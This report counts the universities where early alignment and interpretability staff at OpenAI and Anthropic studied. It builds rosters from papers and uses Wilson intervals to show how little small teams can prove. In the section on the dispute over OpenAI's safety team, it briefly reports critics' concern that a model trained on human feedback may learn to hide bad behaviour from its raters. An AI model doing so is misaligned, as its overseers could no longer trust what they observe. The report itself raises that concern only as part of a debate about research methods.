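# Berkeley and Stanford compared with other universities as sources of frontier AI safety staff

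## The question and how people are counted

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ researchers who try to make those models do what people intend or to understand what goes on inside them. Two universities near San Francisco, the University of California, Berkeley and Stanford University, appear to be the main sources of these researchers, but nobody has published a count that would settle the question. Existing figures cover whole companies rather than safety staff alone. For example, a chart in Briefly's *New ranking* ranks Stanford first and Berkeley second for all OpenAI employees.

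This report compares Berkeley and Stanford with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), New York University (NYU), the University of Toronto, Mila, Oxford and Cambridge. If Berkeley and Stanford have supplied more safety staff, it may be because they are large, because they are close to two of the labs, or because they gave the field something the other six did not.

### The labs and the universities

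OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 and had people working on safety the following year. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, also in San Francisco, in 2021 and made safety research part of its purpose from the beginning. DeepMind started in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and its researchers were publishing on safety by 2016. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California, to form Google DeepMind. For the years before the merger, "DeepMind" means the London company alone.

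Berkeley is about 18 km from San Francisco in a straight line, across the bay, and Stanford is about 45 km to the south. Oxford and Cambridge are each about 80 km from London. MIT, NYU, Toronto and Mila are between 3,600 and 4,400 km from San Francisco and more than 5,000 km from London. Unlike the others, Mila is an AI institute that awards no degrees of its own. It is in Montreal, and its students enrol at the Université de Montréal, McGill and other universities.

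### Who is safety staff

"Safety staff" means lab employees who did alignment or interpretability research. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. A typical project trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Interpretability research is work on understanding what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings, for instance by finding the artificial neurons that respond to curves in a picture.

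That definition is narrow, and a broader one would give a very different count. Fortune (2024) reported in August 2024 that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, later testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to the trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. Growth may account for some of the gap, but Kolter's figure also includes people who build guardrails, run evaluations, carry out investigations and write the model spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The alignment team is one of several groups he counted. A count of where "safety people" studied could therefore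 describe either of two quite different sets of people, and only the smaller one resembles the teams of 2016 to 2022.

"Early" means on a safety team by the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. People who joined later are counted separately. A "feeder" is a university that supplies staff to an employer, whatever the reason. For example, it may teach something rare or be close to the employer.

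### The records that exist

None of the three labs publishes the degrees of its safety staff, so someone has to compile them person by person. University centres often publish more. For example, *Our People*, the staff page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at Berkeley, gives the subject, university and year of each degree held by its founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

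Author lists are the best starting point. A paper names the people who did the work, usually gives their employer at the time, and sometimes notes who did what. Author lists omit anyone whose work was never published, which probably affects engineers more than researchers. Team announcements include some of those people, but they omit anyone who joins later.

AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety, is the closest thing to a public register. Issa Rice began building it in October 2017 with funding from Vipul Naik, and anyone may contribute. Contributors draw on archived team pages, LinkedIn profiles and blog posts, according to the project's code repository. The project is still active, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an update on 30 January 2026.

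AI Watch is useful for finding names but is a poor basis for a count. Rice states that it has "no firm criteria for inclusion". For companies building artificial general intelligence, Rice tries to list only the people who work on safety, but lists everyone when safety staff are hard to tell apart from the rest. Rice also lists office managers at safety organisations. Former staff and interns are often missing, as are many start and end dates. These gaps are a serious problem for studying early teams, because the dates matter and many of the members have since left. The database's table of positions also has no column for degrees.

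### The counting rules

The same rules apply to every team.

- A person enters a roster, the list of people counted for one team, through a named document. That can be an alignment or interpretability paper that gives the lab as the person's employer, or a statement from the lab about who is on the team. An entry in AI Watch can suggest a name but cannot put it on a roster.
- External co-authors stay out. Labs often write papers with academics, and to count a Berkeley professor as a Berkeley recruit would build the answer into the method.
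- Degrees come from the person's own page, a thesis record, or an institution where the person studied or worked. Machine-written profile sites do not qualify, however convenient. One of them files a researcher under Google Gemini and, a line later, places the same researcher at OpenAI.
- An unfinished doctorate counts, with a mark beside it. The university chose and taught that student, even if a lab made an offer before the thesis was done.
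- Postdoctoral and faculty posts go in a separate note. They are jobs, and they show where someone worked before the lab, which is a different matter from where they trained.
- A doctorate counts for Mila if one of these sources places the student there, whichever university awarded the degree.
- If no acceptable source gives a degree, the person stays on the roster as "unknown". Nobody guesses from a co-author's university or a home town.

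Russell has never been on a lab's safety team, but his career shows why the rule on posts is needed. He earned a bachelor's degree from Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate from Stanford in 1986, then joined the Berkeley faculty, where he remains. Most people in the field would call him a Berkeley figure. Under these rules he would be listed with a Stanford doctorate and an Oxford first degree, and Berkeley would appear only in the note on posts.

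Each share is a percentage of the whole roster, including people with no doctorate and people whose degrees are unknown. This makes it easy to see how much the unknowns could change a share. If a team of seven has three members with Berkeley doctorates and two whose degrees are unknown, the true share is between 43% (three of seven) and 71% (five of seven).

People move between the labs. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* reported. Someone who did safety research at two labs belongs on both rosters but counts once in any combined total. People can also be counted twice when their names vary between documents. AI Watch's instructions include a database query to find variants such as "Alex Ray" and "Alexander Ray", and author lists need the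 same check.

### Doctoral origin and the any-degree count

Doctoral origin is the university where a person earned a doctorate, or was working towards one, before joining the lab. In the any-degree count, a person counts towards every university where they studied for a degree.

The counting method can change which university leads. A hypothetical researcher with a bachelor's degree from MIT and a doctorate from Berkeley counts only for Berkeley by doctoral origin, but once for each university by the any-degree count. If we add an engineer with an MIT bachelor's degree and no doctorate, Berkeley still leads one to zero by doctoral origin, but MIT leads two to one by the any-degree count.

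Both counts are valid. Doctoral origin tracks research training, so it fits the claim that a university's research groups produced safety researchers. But it leaves out everyone without a doctorate, including the many strong engineers at labs who never started one. The any-degree count includes them, but it gives a university the same credit for a first degree in physics as for five years in a machine learning group. It also tends to favour universities whose undergraduates go elsewhere for their doctorates. Its shares can add up to more than 100%, because one person can count for two or three universities. Where the two counts rank universities differently, anyone claiming that one university "supplied more" needs to specify which count they used.

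### What a small team can prove

The early teams were small. If three people on a team of seven have Berkeley doctorates, Berkeley's share is 43%, but one different hire would have made it 29% or 57%. A confidence interval gives a range that accounts for this kind of chance variation.

The version used here is the Wilson interval, also known as the score interval. Suppose the lab's hiring has some underlying tendency *p* to pick people with Berkeley doctorates. A team of *n* people would then contain *np* of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). The 95% interval consists of every value of *p* for which the actual number, *x*, lies within 1.96 standard deviations of that average. Its two ends are the solutions of

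(*x* − *np*)² = 1.96² × *np*(1 − *p*)

For *x* = 3 and *n* = 7, the range runs from 15.8% to 75.0%. If the true share were at the low end, a team of seven would have 1.1 Berkeley doctorates on average, and three would be about the most that chance would plausibly produce. At the high end, the average would be 5.2, and three would be about the fewest.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it would give 6% to 80%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the proportion of Wald intervals containing the true value varies erratically and can be far from the intended 95%, and that the usual advice on when the formula is safe is unreliable. For small samples they recommend Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval. Public health analysts, who often work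 with small counts, also favor Wilson's. Eayres (2008), in *Commonly used public health statistics and their confidence intervals*, prefers it partly because it still works when the count is zero. The Washington State Department of Health's *Guidelines for Using Confidence Intervals for Public Health Assessment* (2012) recommend it for samples of every size.

With eight universities and teams this small, a university will often have nobody on a team. A university with nobody on a team of seven gets an interval of 0% to 35%, which overlaps Berkeley's. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two shares are the same, as Eayres warns, so it is better to compare the shares directly. If two universities were equally likely to supply each recruit, three recruits from the pair would all come from the same university a quarter of the time, so a three-to-zero split is weak evidence of a real difference.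 The interval narrows slowly as the number of people grows. For 30 people out of 70, which is also 43%, it is still 32% to 55%.

If the roster lists the whole team, nobody drew a sample, so the answer to a purely descriptive question about the team has no uncertainty. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with data on all 50 American states. A difference between two groups of states at one moment is known with certainty, so its standard error should be zero. Three of seven is likewise an exact description of the team.

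Health statisticians want to estimate the underlying risk. A death register is also complete, but Eayres treats the year's deaths as one of the outcomes that the same circumstances could have produced. The Washington guidelines go further and reject the view that complete data need no interval. For a lab, the 16% to 75% interval describes a tendency in hiring, assuming that the same lab in the same conditions might have ended up with a different seven people. That assumption is reasonable but hard to define precisely. Abadie and colleagues complain that researchers often report such intervals without being able to say what the wider population is. The same complaint applies here, where the population would be a set of hypothetical OpenAIs hiring in 2016.

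Counting where staff studied does not explain why some universities supply more of them. Even a complete count would not show what would have happened under other conditions, such as whom Anthropic would have hired if it had opened in Boston. A Wilson interval does not measure that uncertainty, so it cannot show whether the differences come from a university's size, its distance from the labs or the training it provides.

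It also treats each hire as independent of the others, which is doubtful for a small team whose first members may recruit people they already know. The Washington guidelines describe the same problem with hospital admissions. Someone admitted once for asthma is more likely to be admitted again, and methods that ignore this can produce intervals that are too narrow. If one Berkeley graduate joins a lab and brings in two friends from the same research group, the three hires are closer to one independent choice than to three, and the interval of 16% to 75% is too narrow.

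## OpenAI's safety team, 2016 to 2020

By April 2019, OpenAI had split its safety researchers into four groups. Geoffrey Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides from a talk, divided the lab's work into capability, safety and policy, and placed four subteams under safety:

- Reflection trained models on people's judgements. The name refers to the answers that people would still endorse "after reflection".
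- Clarity did interpretability research. Its plan was just to look at what networks compute for now, and later to train away or cut out anything bad.
- Foresight studied how neural networks improve as they grow, to help predict whether and when artificial general intelligence might arrive.
- Robustness worked on what can go wrong even when the training objective is right, such as disasters during training or bad behaviour on unusual inputs.

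Irving did not list the members of any subteam. Papers from 2020 supply the names for Reflection and Clarity, and some of those for Foresight, but this report has no list for Robustness. Foresight also doesn't fit the definition of safety staff well, because predicting how well a larger model will perform is neither alignment nor interpretability research. But OpenAI put the work under safety, so the final table gives Foresight its own column, which readers can exclude.

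Most of the talk was about a problem for Reflection. The basic method was to ask people many questions about what is good, train a model called a reward predictor to imitate their answers, and then train the AI system to score well with the predictor. This might fail once a system's answers become too hard for people to judge. Irving discussed two remedies. In amplification, a person asks the AI a series of smaller questions and uses the answers to judge its answer to the big one. In debate, two AI agents take turns arguing, for 20 to 100 sentences in total. A person then decides which agent made the truest and most useful point, and the winner scores 1 and the loser −1.

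Irving compared the two methods using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. If the human judge is a program that runs in polynomial time (no faster growth than a fixed power of the problem's size), ideal versions of both methods could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Paul Christiano, who led Reflection, had trained in complexity theory. Irving also argued that the work needed people who could run experiments on humans, and OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists to do it. The team might therefore look for staff outside machine learning groups as well as within them.

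### The first safety hires

OpenAI introduced its early staff in small batches of biographies. *Team++*, from spring 2016, has eleven, including those of some well-known machine learning researchers, and none mentions safety. The lab was then focusing on unsupervised and reinforcement learning.

The next batch included Christiano, whom Greg Brockman introduced in *Team update* (2016) as a PhD student at Berkeley who had "written extensively about AI safety". He also mentioned Christiano's prizes at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, for research on optimization and online learning. In August 2016 OpenAI welcomed Dario Amodei from Google Brain, describing him as a lead author of a speech recognition system and a main co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on accidents in machine learning. The announcement did not mention Amodei's degrees.

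Both men had therefore written about safety before joining OpenAI, but only Christiano's introduction mentioned a university. He began as an intern and had become a full-time employee by January 2017, when OpenAI's *Team update* put the staff at 45. That explains why Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) dates his time at the lab from 2017.

The four announcements introduce 44 people, and these two are the only ones whose biographies mention AI safety. Many entries name no university, but six people have a stated connection to MIT, four to Berkeley and two to Stanford. None of the six is described as having an MIT doctorate. They include an undergraduate, a recent graduate and someone with a master's degree. MIT's strength in the any-degree count for the safety team may therefore reflect OpenAI's hiring in general more than anything specific to safety.

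### Reflection

Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, wrote in 2022 that Reflection had been the main group working on alignment, apart from interpretability, at the end of 2020. It then had seven members, all of whom had co-written a paper on summarization, which makes it the best-documented of the four subteams.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They paid people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict which one a person would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to train another model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the output of a fairly small model trained this way to the original human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.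 The work clearly counts as alignment research under the definition used here, and the researchers said that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI were part of their motivation.

In a footnote, Stiennon and colleagues call the work a joint project of the Reflection team and identify Christiano as its lead. Asterisks link all nine authors except Amodei and Alec Radford to that note.

| Reflection member | Doctoral origin | Other degrees |
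|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano (lead) | Berkeley, computer science | MIT, BS in mathematics |
| Nisan Stiennon | Stanford, mathematics, 2013 | Not checked |
| Chelsea Voss | No doctorate | MIT, first degree 2015 and M.Eng. 2016 |
| Long Ouyang | Not checked | Not checked |
| Jeff Wu | Not checked | Not checked |
| Daniel Ziegler | Not checked | Not checked |
| Ryan Lowe | Not checked | Not checked |

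"Not checked" means that nobody looked for the person's degrees for this count. Some of these people's degrees are probably easy to find.

If only doctorates count, Berkeley and Stanford tie with one member, or 14% of the roster, each. If any degree counts, MIT leads with two members, or 29%, and Berkeley and Stanford still have one each. The leading university changes with the method because Christiano has degrees from both Berkeley and MIT, and Voss has no doctorate.

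The four unchecked members could easily overturn either result. A single Berkeley doctorate among them would break the tie with Stanford, and four would raise Berkeley's share to 71%. MIT's any-degree share could be anywhere from 29% to 100%, because Stiennon's first degree is also unchecked. Even if all four trained elsewhere, the Wilson interval for Berkeley's share of doctorates, one in seven, would run from 3% to 51%.

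The three known careers show more clearly what a university gets credit for. Paul Christiano has a doctorate from Berkeley and a mathematics degree from MIT, according to NIST (2024), the US standards agency that later employed him. He belonged to Berkeley's theory group, according to *Paul Christiano*, a page from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He was already writing about AI safety as a student. At OpenAI he led the research for "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" (2017), an early paper on the method that Reflection later applied to summaries. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

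Stiennon took a much less direct route. His Stanford thesis was in algebraic topology, the study of shapes through algebra, and Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Nisan Stiennon* lists its title as "The moduli space of real curves and a Z/2-equivariant Madsen-Weiss theorem". According to Future of Life Institute's *Nisan Stiennon*, he worked as a software engineer at Google from 2014, partly on YouTube's recommendation system, and joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2018, five years after leaving Stanford. Under the rules, his doctorate counts fully for Stanford, but it is hard to see how Stanford could have taught him alignment research.

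He also has a connection to Berkeley, but it doesn't count here because it came after he left OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute lists him in its class of 2022 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he worked on the theory of agents.

Chelsea Voss joined as an engineer. According to Voss's blog, Voss majored in computer science at MIT, minored in mathematics and wrote a master's thesis on programming languages for computational biology. In autumn 2016 Voss was a software engineer at Wave, a money transfer company. Stiennon and colleagues describe Voss as a full-time contributor for most of the summarization project.

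### Clarity

The list of Clarity's members comes from the Circuits articles, a series in the online journal Distill on what individual neurons in an image-recognition network do. The network, InceptionV1, has around 10,000 distinct neurons, which Distill described as a large number but within reach of a group effort.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues opened the series in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. They argued that neurons often detect something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head, and that the connections between neurons form "circuits" that people can read as small algorithms. They traced how a network recognises a car by combining wheels and windows. They also warned that some neurons respond to unrelated things, including one that reacts to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

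All six authors gave OpenAI as their employer, and a note at the end sets out who did what:

- Chris Olah wrote most of the text. Olah had begun trying to explain neurons through their connections in 2018, built several of the tools for doing it and advised the others.
- Nick Cammarata studied curve detectors in depth and mapped much larger circuits.
- Gabriel Goh found the first recurring pattern in the circuits and explained how several neurons work.
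- Ludwig Schubert analysed neurons that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine detail.
- Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built software for the research, with help from Schubert and Cammarata.

ML Anthology's *Distill 2020*, an index of the journal's papers for that year, lists the same six people as authors of two later articles. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published in December, lists a seventh person, Voss, again with OpenAI as employer. It still lists Schubert as an author, but without an employer. Schubert stays on the roster because the rules require only one paper, and Voss joins it while also belonging to Reflection.

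The citation for the whole series also lists Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim. Distill had opened the series to outside contributors, and the citation doesn't give employers, so this report leaves both off OpenAI's roster.

Clarity therefore has seven people, and only Voss's degrees have been checked. No university has a confirmed member in the count by doctorate, and only MIT has one in the count by any degree, which is too few to support a ranking. Because the degrees of Olah and the other five are unchecked, it is unknown how many of the team lacked a doctorate or had no degree at all. This gap matters more for Clarity than for a typical research group, because a large part of the work was building tools, which people can become good at without a doctorate.

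The team had contacts at several of the universities compared here. Olah presented early versions of the ideas informally at Mila and at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Neuroscience, and Olah and colleagues thank a long list of academic neuroscientists for criticism. A lab could find future staff through such contacts, but giving a talk at a university does not make its students recruits, so none of these contacts is counted here.

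### Foresight

No document names the members of Foresight. The best substitute is a paper on the subject that Irving assigned to it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law when researchers increase its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. When data and training time are not holding a model back, doubling its size reduces its loss by about 5%. Labs can use such patterns to estimate how good a larger model will be before paying for it.

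The paper has ten authors. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and Tom Henighan ran experiments on an older type of network for comparison. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Radford worked on an efficient implementation of the models. Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford prepared the text datasets. Amodei gave guidance throughout.

The list probably overstates Foresight's size, because some of the ten may not have been members. Wu was a member of Reflection when the summarization paper came out eight months later. Gray had joined OpenAI in 2016 as an expert on making networks run fast on graphics chips, and specialists like Gray may have helped with a scaling project without ever belonging to a safety team. The list could also leave out members who worked on something else.

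Kaplan stays on the list because the paper gives his affiliations as Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI. This report does not count Johns Hopkins as a source of safety staff on the basis of his post there.

Brown is the only one of the ten whose education is known even in part. He had studied computational cognitive science at MIT, according to OpenAI's January 2017 announcement, which does not specify his degree. MIT therefore accounts for one of the ten when any degree is counted. The doctoral origins of all ten are unchecked, so no university can be ranked first on that measure.

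### The dispute over who counted

In 2022, Hilton tried to correct the impression that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left to found Anthropic. He wrote that of the seven Reflection members named on the summarization paper, four were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic. He acknowledged separately that Olah, who led interpretability, had left and that most interpretability research at OpenAI had then stopped.

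Critics accepted the numbers but objected to the choice of team. One replied that many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety and then worked in other roles, often as engineers, and that a substantial number of them had left. Howie Lempel posted a list of departures to show how the results changed with a wider definition. The list included executives who had overseen safety work, the leaders of the scaling research and several people from the policy team. Lempel warned readers not to rely on it too heavily, because it was a quick summary of public information, partly from LinkedIn, by someone with almost no inside knowledge of OpenAI.

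Hilton then added a note that his figure did not fully describe the split, and he later regretted raising the subject without covering it adequately. OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer had reviewed his draft, which is a reason for caution about its general tone, but anyone can check the membership of Reflection against the footnote in the paper.

The two sides were mostly answering different questions. One was who did alignment research as their job, and Hilton's seven are a reasonable answer to that for everything except interpretability. The other was who made OpenAI take safety seriously, and that list has to include managers and perhaps engineers elsewhere in the company. Publications are a poor guide to who those people were, and people's motives for joining a lab are much harder to document than their work.

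People disagreed more deeply about the work itself. Hilton estimated that in 2022 OpenAI had about 100 researchers on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. One critic thought safety had around ten full-time equivalents or fewer, because some projects Hilton counted as alignment seemed mainly intended to make products more useful. Others objected to training on human feedback in general, arguing that a model that learns to please its raters may learn to hide bad behaviour from them. Defenders replied that researchers can all be working on alignment even if they disagree about which approach will work.

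If the harshest critics are right, the count should exclude Reflection, and with it both of the known doctorates. That seems too strict for a count of people, because the definition used here depends on what researchers were trying to do. Someone who worked on alignment and failed, or even made the problem worse, would still count.

The counting rules produce a list between Hilton's and Lempel's. It starts with the seven members of Reflection. Clarity adds six more, because Voss is already counted. Amodei and Radford were not on the team but are included because they co-wrote the summarization paper while at OpenAI. Irving, whose degrees are also unchecked, is included for the 2019 talk, which makes 16. The scaling paper adds another seven, for a total of 23. The list excludes a further seven people on Lempel's list who wrote none of these papers.

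The rules for inclusion on the roster can be crude. Radford qualifies because he co-authored one paper, although few people would call him a safety researcher and OpenAI introduced him in 2016 as the creator of a system for generating images. A manager who hired and protected the safety team would not qualify without a co-authored paper.

Widening the list does little to settle which university leads, because the degrees of nearly everyone it adds are unchecked. Berkeley and Stanford each have one known doctorate, which is 14% of Hilton's seven, 6% of the 16 and 4% of the 23. MIT's any-degree share falls from 29% to 13% when the list grows to 16, and stays at 13% with Foresight included because Brown joins MIT's count. These are minimum shares, so the declines don't show that the wider group was less likely to have studied at those universities.

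The table below combines the rosters and counts each person once in the total. A zero means that nobody has yet been traced to that university. Because 20 of the 23 doctoral origins are unchecked, Berkeley's share of doctorates could be from 4% to 91%, and Toronto or Mila could be ahead. The people whose degrees are known are also not a random sample. Christiano's degrees, for example, are easy to find because he later took public positions. The total might be slightly too low, since it does not draw on the full author lists of "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" or "AI safety via debate" (2018), a paper on the method in Irving's talk.

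| University | Reflection, doctoral origin | Clarity, doctoral origin | Foresight (authors of the scaling paper), doctoral origin | Whole team, doctoral origin | Whole team, any degree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Berkeley | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stanford | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NYU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toronto | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mila | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
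| Oxford | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cambridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other universities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No doctorate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Not checked | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| People on the roster | 7 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 23 |

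## Anthropic's first alignment and interpretability staff, 2021 to 2022

Six of the 23 people on OpenAI's roster also appear in Anthropic's first papers: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, according to The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026). Dario Amodei left amid disagreements over how to develop AI safely and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five colleagues.

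Anthropic therefore inherited part of its university mix from OpenAI's hiring between 2016 and 2020. If we treated the two labs' staff as independent evidence that both companies favoured the same university, we would be counting some hiring decisions twice.

### The seven founders

The founders are the first group in this count whose education is known for every member.

| Founder | Doctorate | Other degrees |
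|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Princeton, physics | Stanford, first degree (began at Caltech) |
| Daniela Amodei | None | University of California, Santa Cruz, English literature |
| Jared Kaplan | Harvard, physics | Stanford, physics and mathematics |
| Sam McCandlish | Stanford, theoretical physics | Brandeis, BS in physics and mathematics, MS in physics |
| Tom Brown | None | MIT, M.Eng. |
| Jack Clark | None | East Anglia, English literature and creative writing |
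| Chris Olah | None | None (left Toronto without a degree) |

The Hertz Foundation, a charity that funds doctoral students in the sciences, supported both Amodei and Kaplan. The foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD* lists a thesis on measuring the collective behaviour of neural circuits, and its *Jared Kaplan* lists one called "Aspects of Holography". McCandlish wrote in a profile for the US Department of Energy, *Samuel Russel McCandlish* (2012), that he was about to start a doctorate at Stanford. He finished it, according to *Nền tảng học vấn của 7 tỷ phú sáng lập Anthropic* (2026), an account of the founders' education in the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress.

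*Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, reports that only three of the seven founders have doctorates. The Org's *Tom Brown*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists Brown's M.Eng., but counting him under MIT doesn't depend on that entry because OpenAI's 2017 announcement had already placed him at MIT.

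Olah has no undergraduate degree, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that interviewed him. He dropped out of university to help defend an acquaintance against bogus criminal charges, began doing machine learning research on his own and eventually got an internship at Google Brain. This report still gives Toronto an any-degree entry for his unfinished studies, but a count of finished degrees only would exclude it.

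Stanford, Princeton and Harvard each awarded a doctorate to one of Anthropic's seven founders. Counting degrees of any level, Stanford has three of the seven (43%), and MIT and Toronto have one each. Berkeley has none on either count, since Daniela Amodei's degree is from another University of California campus. These shares don't need a Wilson interval because the founders weren't hires.

All three founders with doctorates studied at Stanford, but two of them took only a first degree there before moving to the east coast. Stanford would look stronger still if jobs were included, because Amodei was a postdoc at its medical school and Kaplan at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory that Stanford runs. The counting rules exclude these posts from the totals.

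Kaplan and Amodei met through the Hertz fellowship, not at Stanford, so at least one of the personal ties behind Anthropic would not appear in a count of universities. VnExpress reports that they got to know each other in the mid-2000s, when they shared a car to an event for fellows. Kaplan joined OpenAI as a research adviser in 2019, three years after Amodei.

### Two papers with nearly the same authors

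Anthropic published two papers in December 2021 whose author lists serve as rosters of its early alignment and interpretability staff. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested simple ways to make a language model "helpful, honest, and harmless", their definition of an aligned AI. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

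One method put a 4,600-word prompt, made of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, in front of the user's question. This improved the models' scores on the team's alignment tests and reduced the large models' ability little or not at all. The researchers also compared training a model to imitate good answers with training it to predict which answers people prefer. Predicting preferences worked much better than imitation when answers could be ranked from worse to better, as with summaries, but made little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong.

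The interpretability roster is taken from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The researchers studied how language models with at most two layers work, compared with 96 layers in GPT-3. They found that some attention heads, the components that move information between words, find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. These "induction heads" appeared only in the two-layer models, because they rely on another head in the layer below.

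The author lists of the alignment and interpretability papers are closer to a staff directory than to the membership of two research teams. The alignment paper has 22 authors. The interpretability paper has 25, the same 22 plus Neel Nanda, Tom Conerly and Liane Lovitt. Clark, a former journalist who worked on policy, is an author of both papers. Daniela Amodei is the only founder who is an author of neither.

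Fortunately, both papers mark their core research contributors and describe what people did. Adding the project leader to the marked researchers gives seven people for alignment:

- Kaplan conceived and led the project, and ran many of the experiments on prompting.
- Yuntao Bai gathered the data for an extra stage of training on public preferences, such as votes on Stack Exchange, and ran those experiments.
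- Anna Chen compared imitation with preference training as models grew.
- Amanda Askell developed the definition of alignment, and found and trained the workers who talked to the models.
- Deep Ganguli measured how often the models produced toxic text.
- Dawn Drain trained the models that write code.
- Ben Mann built most of the interface through which people talked to the models and led data collection.

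Mann's work sounds more like engineering than research, but he is counted here because the paper lists him as a core researcher. Catherine Olsson is not counted because the paper doesn't list her as one, although she wrote the prompt with Kaplan and is credited with crucial ideas about alignment. Including her would raise the total from seven to eight but would not add a confirmed member to any university's count.

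For interpretability, the same method gives four people: Nelson Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and the project's leader, Olah. Nanda supports this in his later *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where he calls the paper a team effort by everyone at Anthropic but singles out Olah, Elhage and Olsson. Nanda had left the company by then, so a current staff page would not have listed him.

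Most of the other authors built or ran the systems the research needed. Nicholas Joseph and Henighan worked on the software for training large models, Andy Jones on the software for generating text from them, and Nova DasSarma on the computing cluster. Brown and McCandlish led much of this work. Dario Amodei mainly advised on the alignment project, but he contributed heavily to the framing of ideas in the interpretability paper.

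### The count

Each cell in the table gives two counts of staff, first by where they did their doctorate and then by where they earned any degree. The last column leaves out former OpenAI staff.

| University | Alignment, core | Alignment, all authors | Interpretability, core | Interpretability, all authors | All authors, without former OpenAI staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Berkeley | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
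| Stanford | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| MIT | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| NYU | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Toronto | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Mila, Oxford and Cambridge | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Other universities | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| No doctorate | 0 / – | 3 / – | 2 / – | 4 / – | 1 / – |
| Unknown | 5 / 5 | 15 / 15 | 2 / 3 | 17 / 18 | 11 / 12 |
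| People on the roster | 7 | 22 | 4 | 25 | 13 |

Stanford could have one more author than the table shows. The Org's *Tom Henighan* places Henighan in Stanford's physics doctoral programme, with research at SLAC. The counting rules exclude anonymous directories like this one, so the table lists him as unknown. Accepting the source would add one to Stanford in both "all authors" columns, on both counts.

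Among all the authors, Stanford and NYU tie for the most doctorates, with one person each, but Stanford leads with three people when any degree counts. In the core alignment group, Ganguli's doctorate from NYU is the only confirmed one from the eight universities. NYU, Berkeley and Stanford tie in that group at one person each when any degree counts.

Ganguli's website lists a doctorate in computational neuroscience from NYU and a first degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley. He had also been the founding research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He could plausibly be counted under any of these universities, but the doctoral count places him under NYU, the only one of the three outside the Bay Area.

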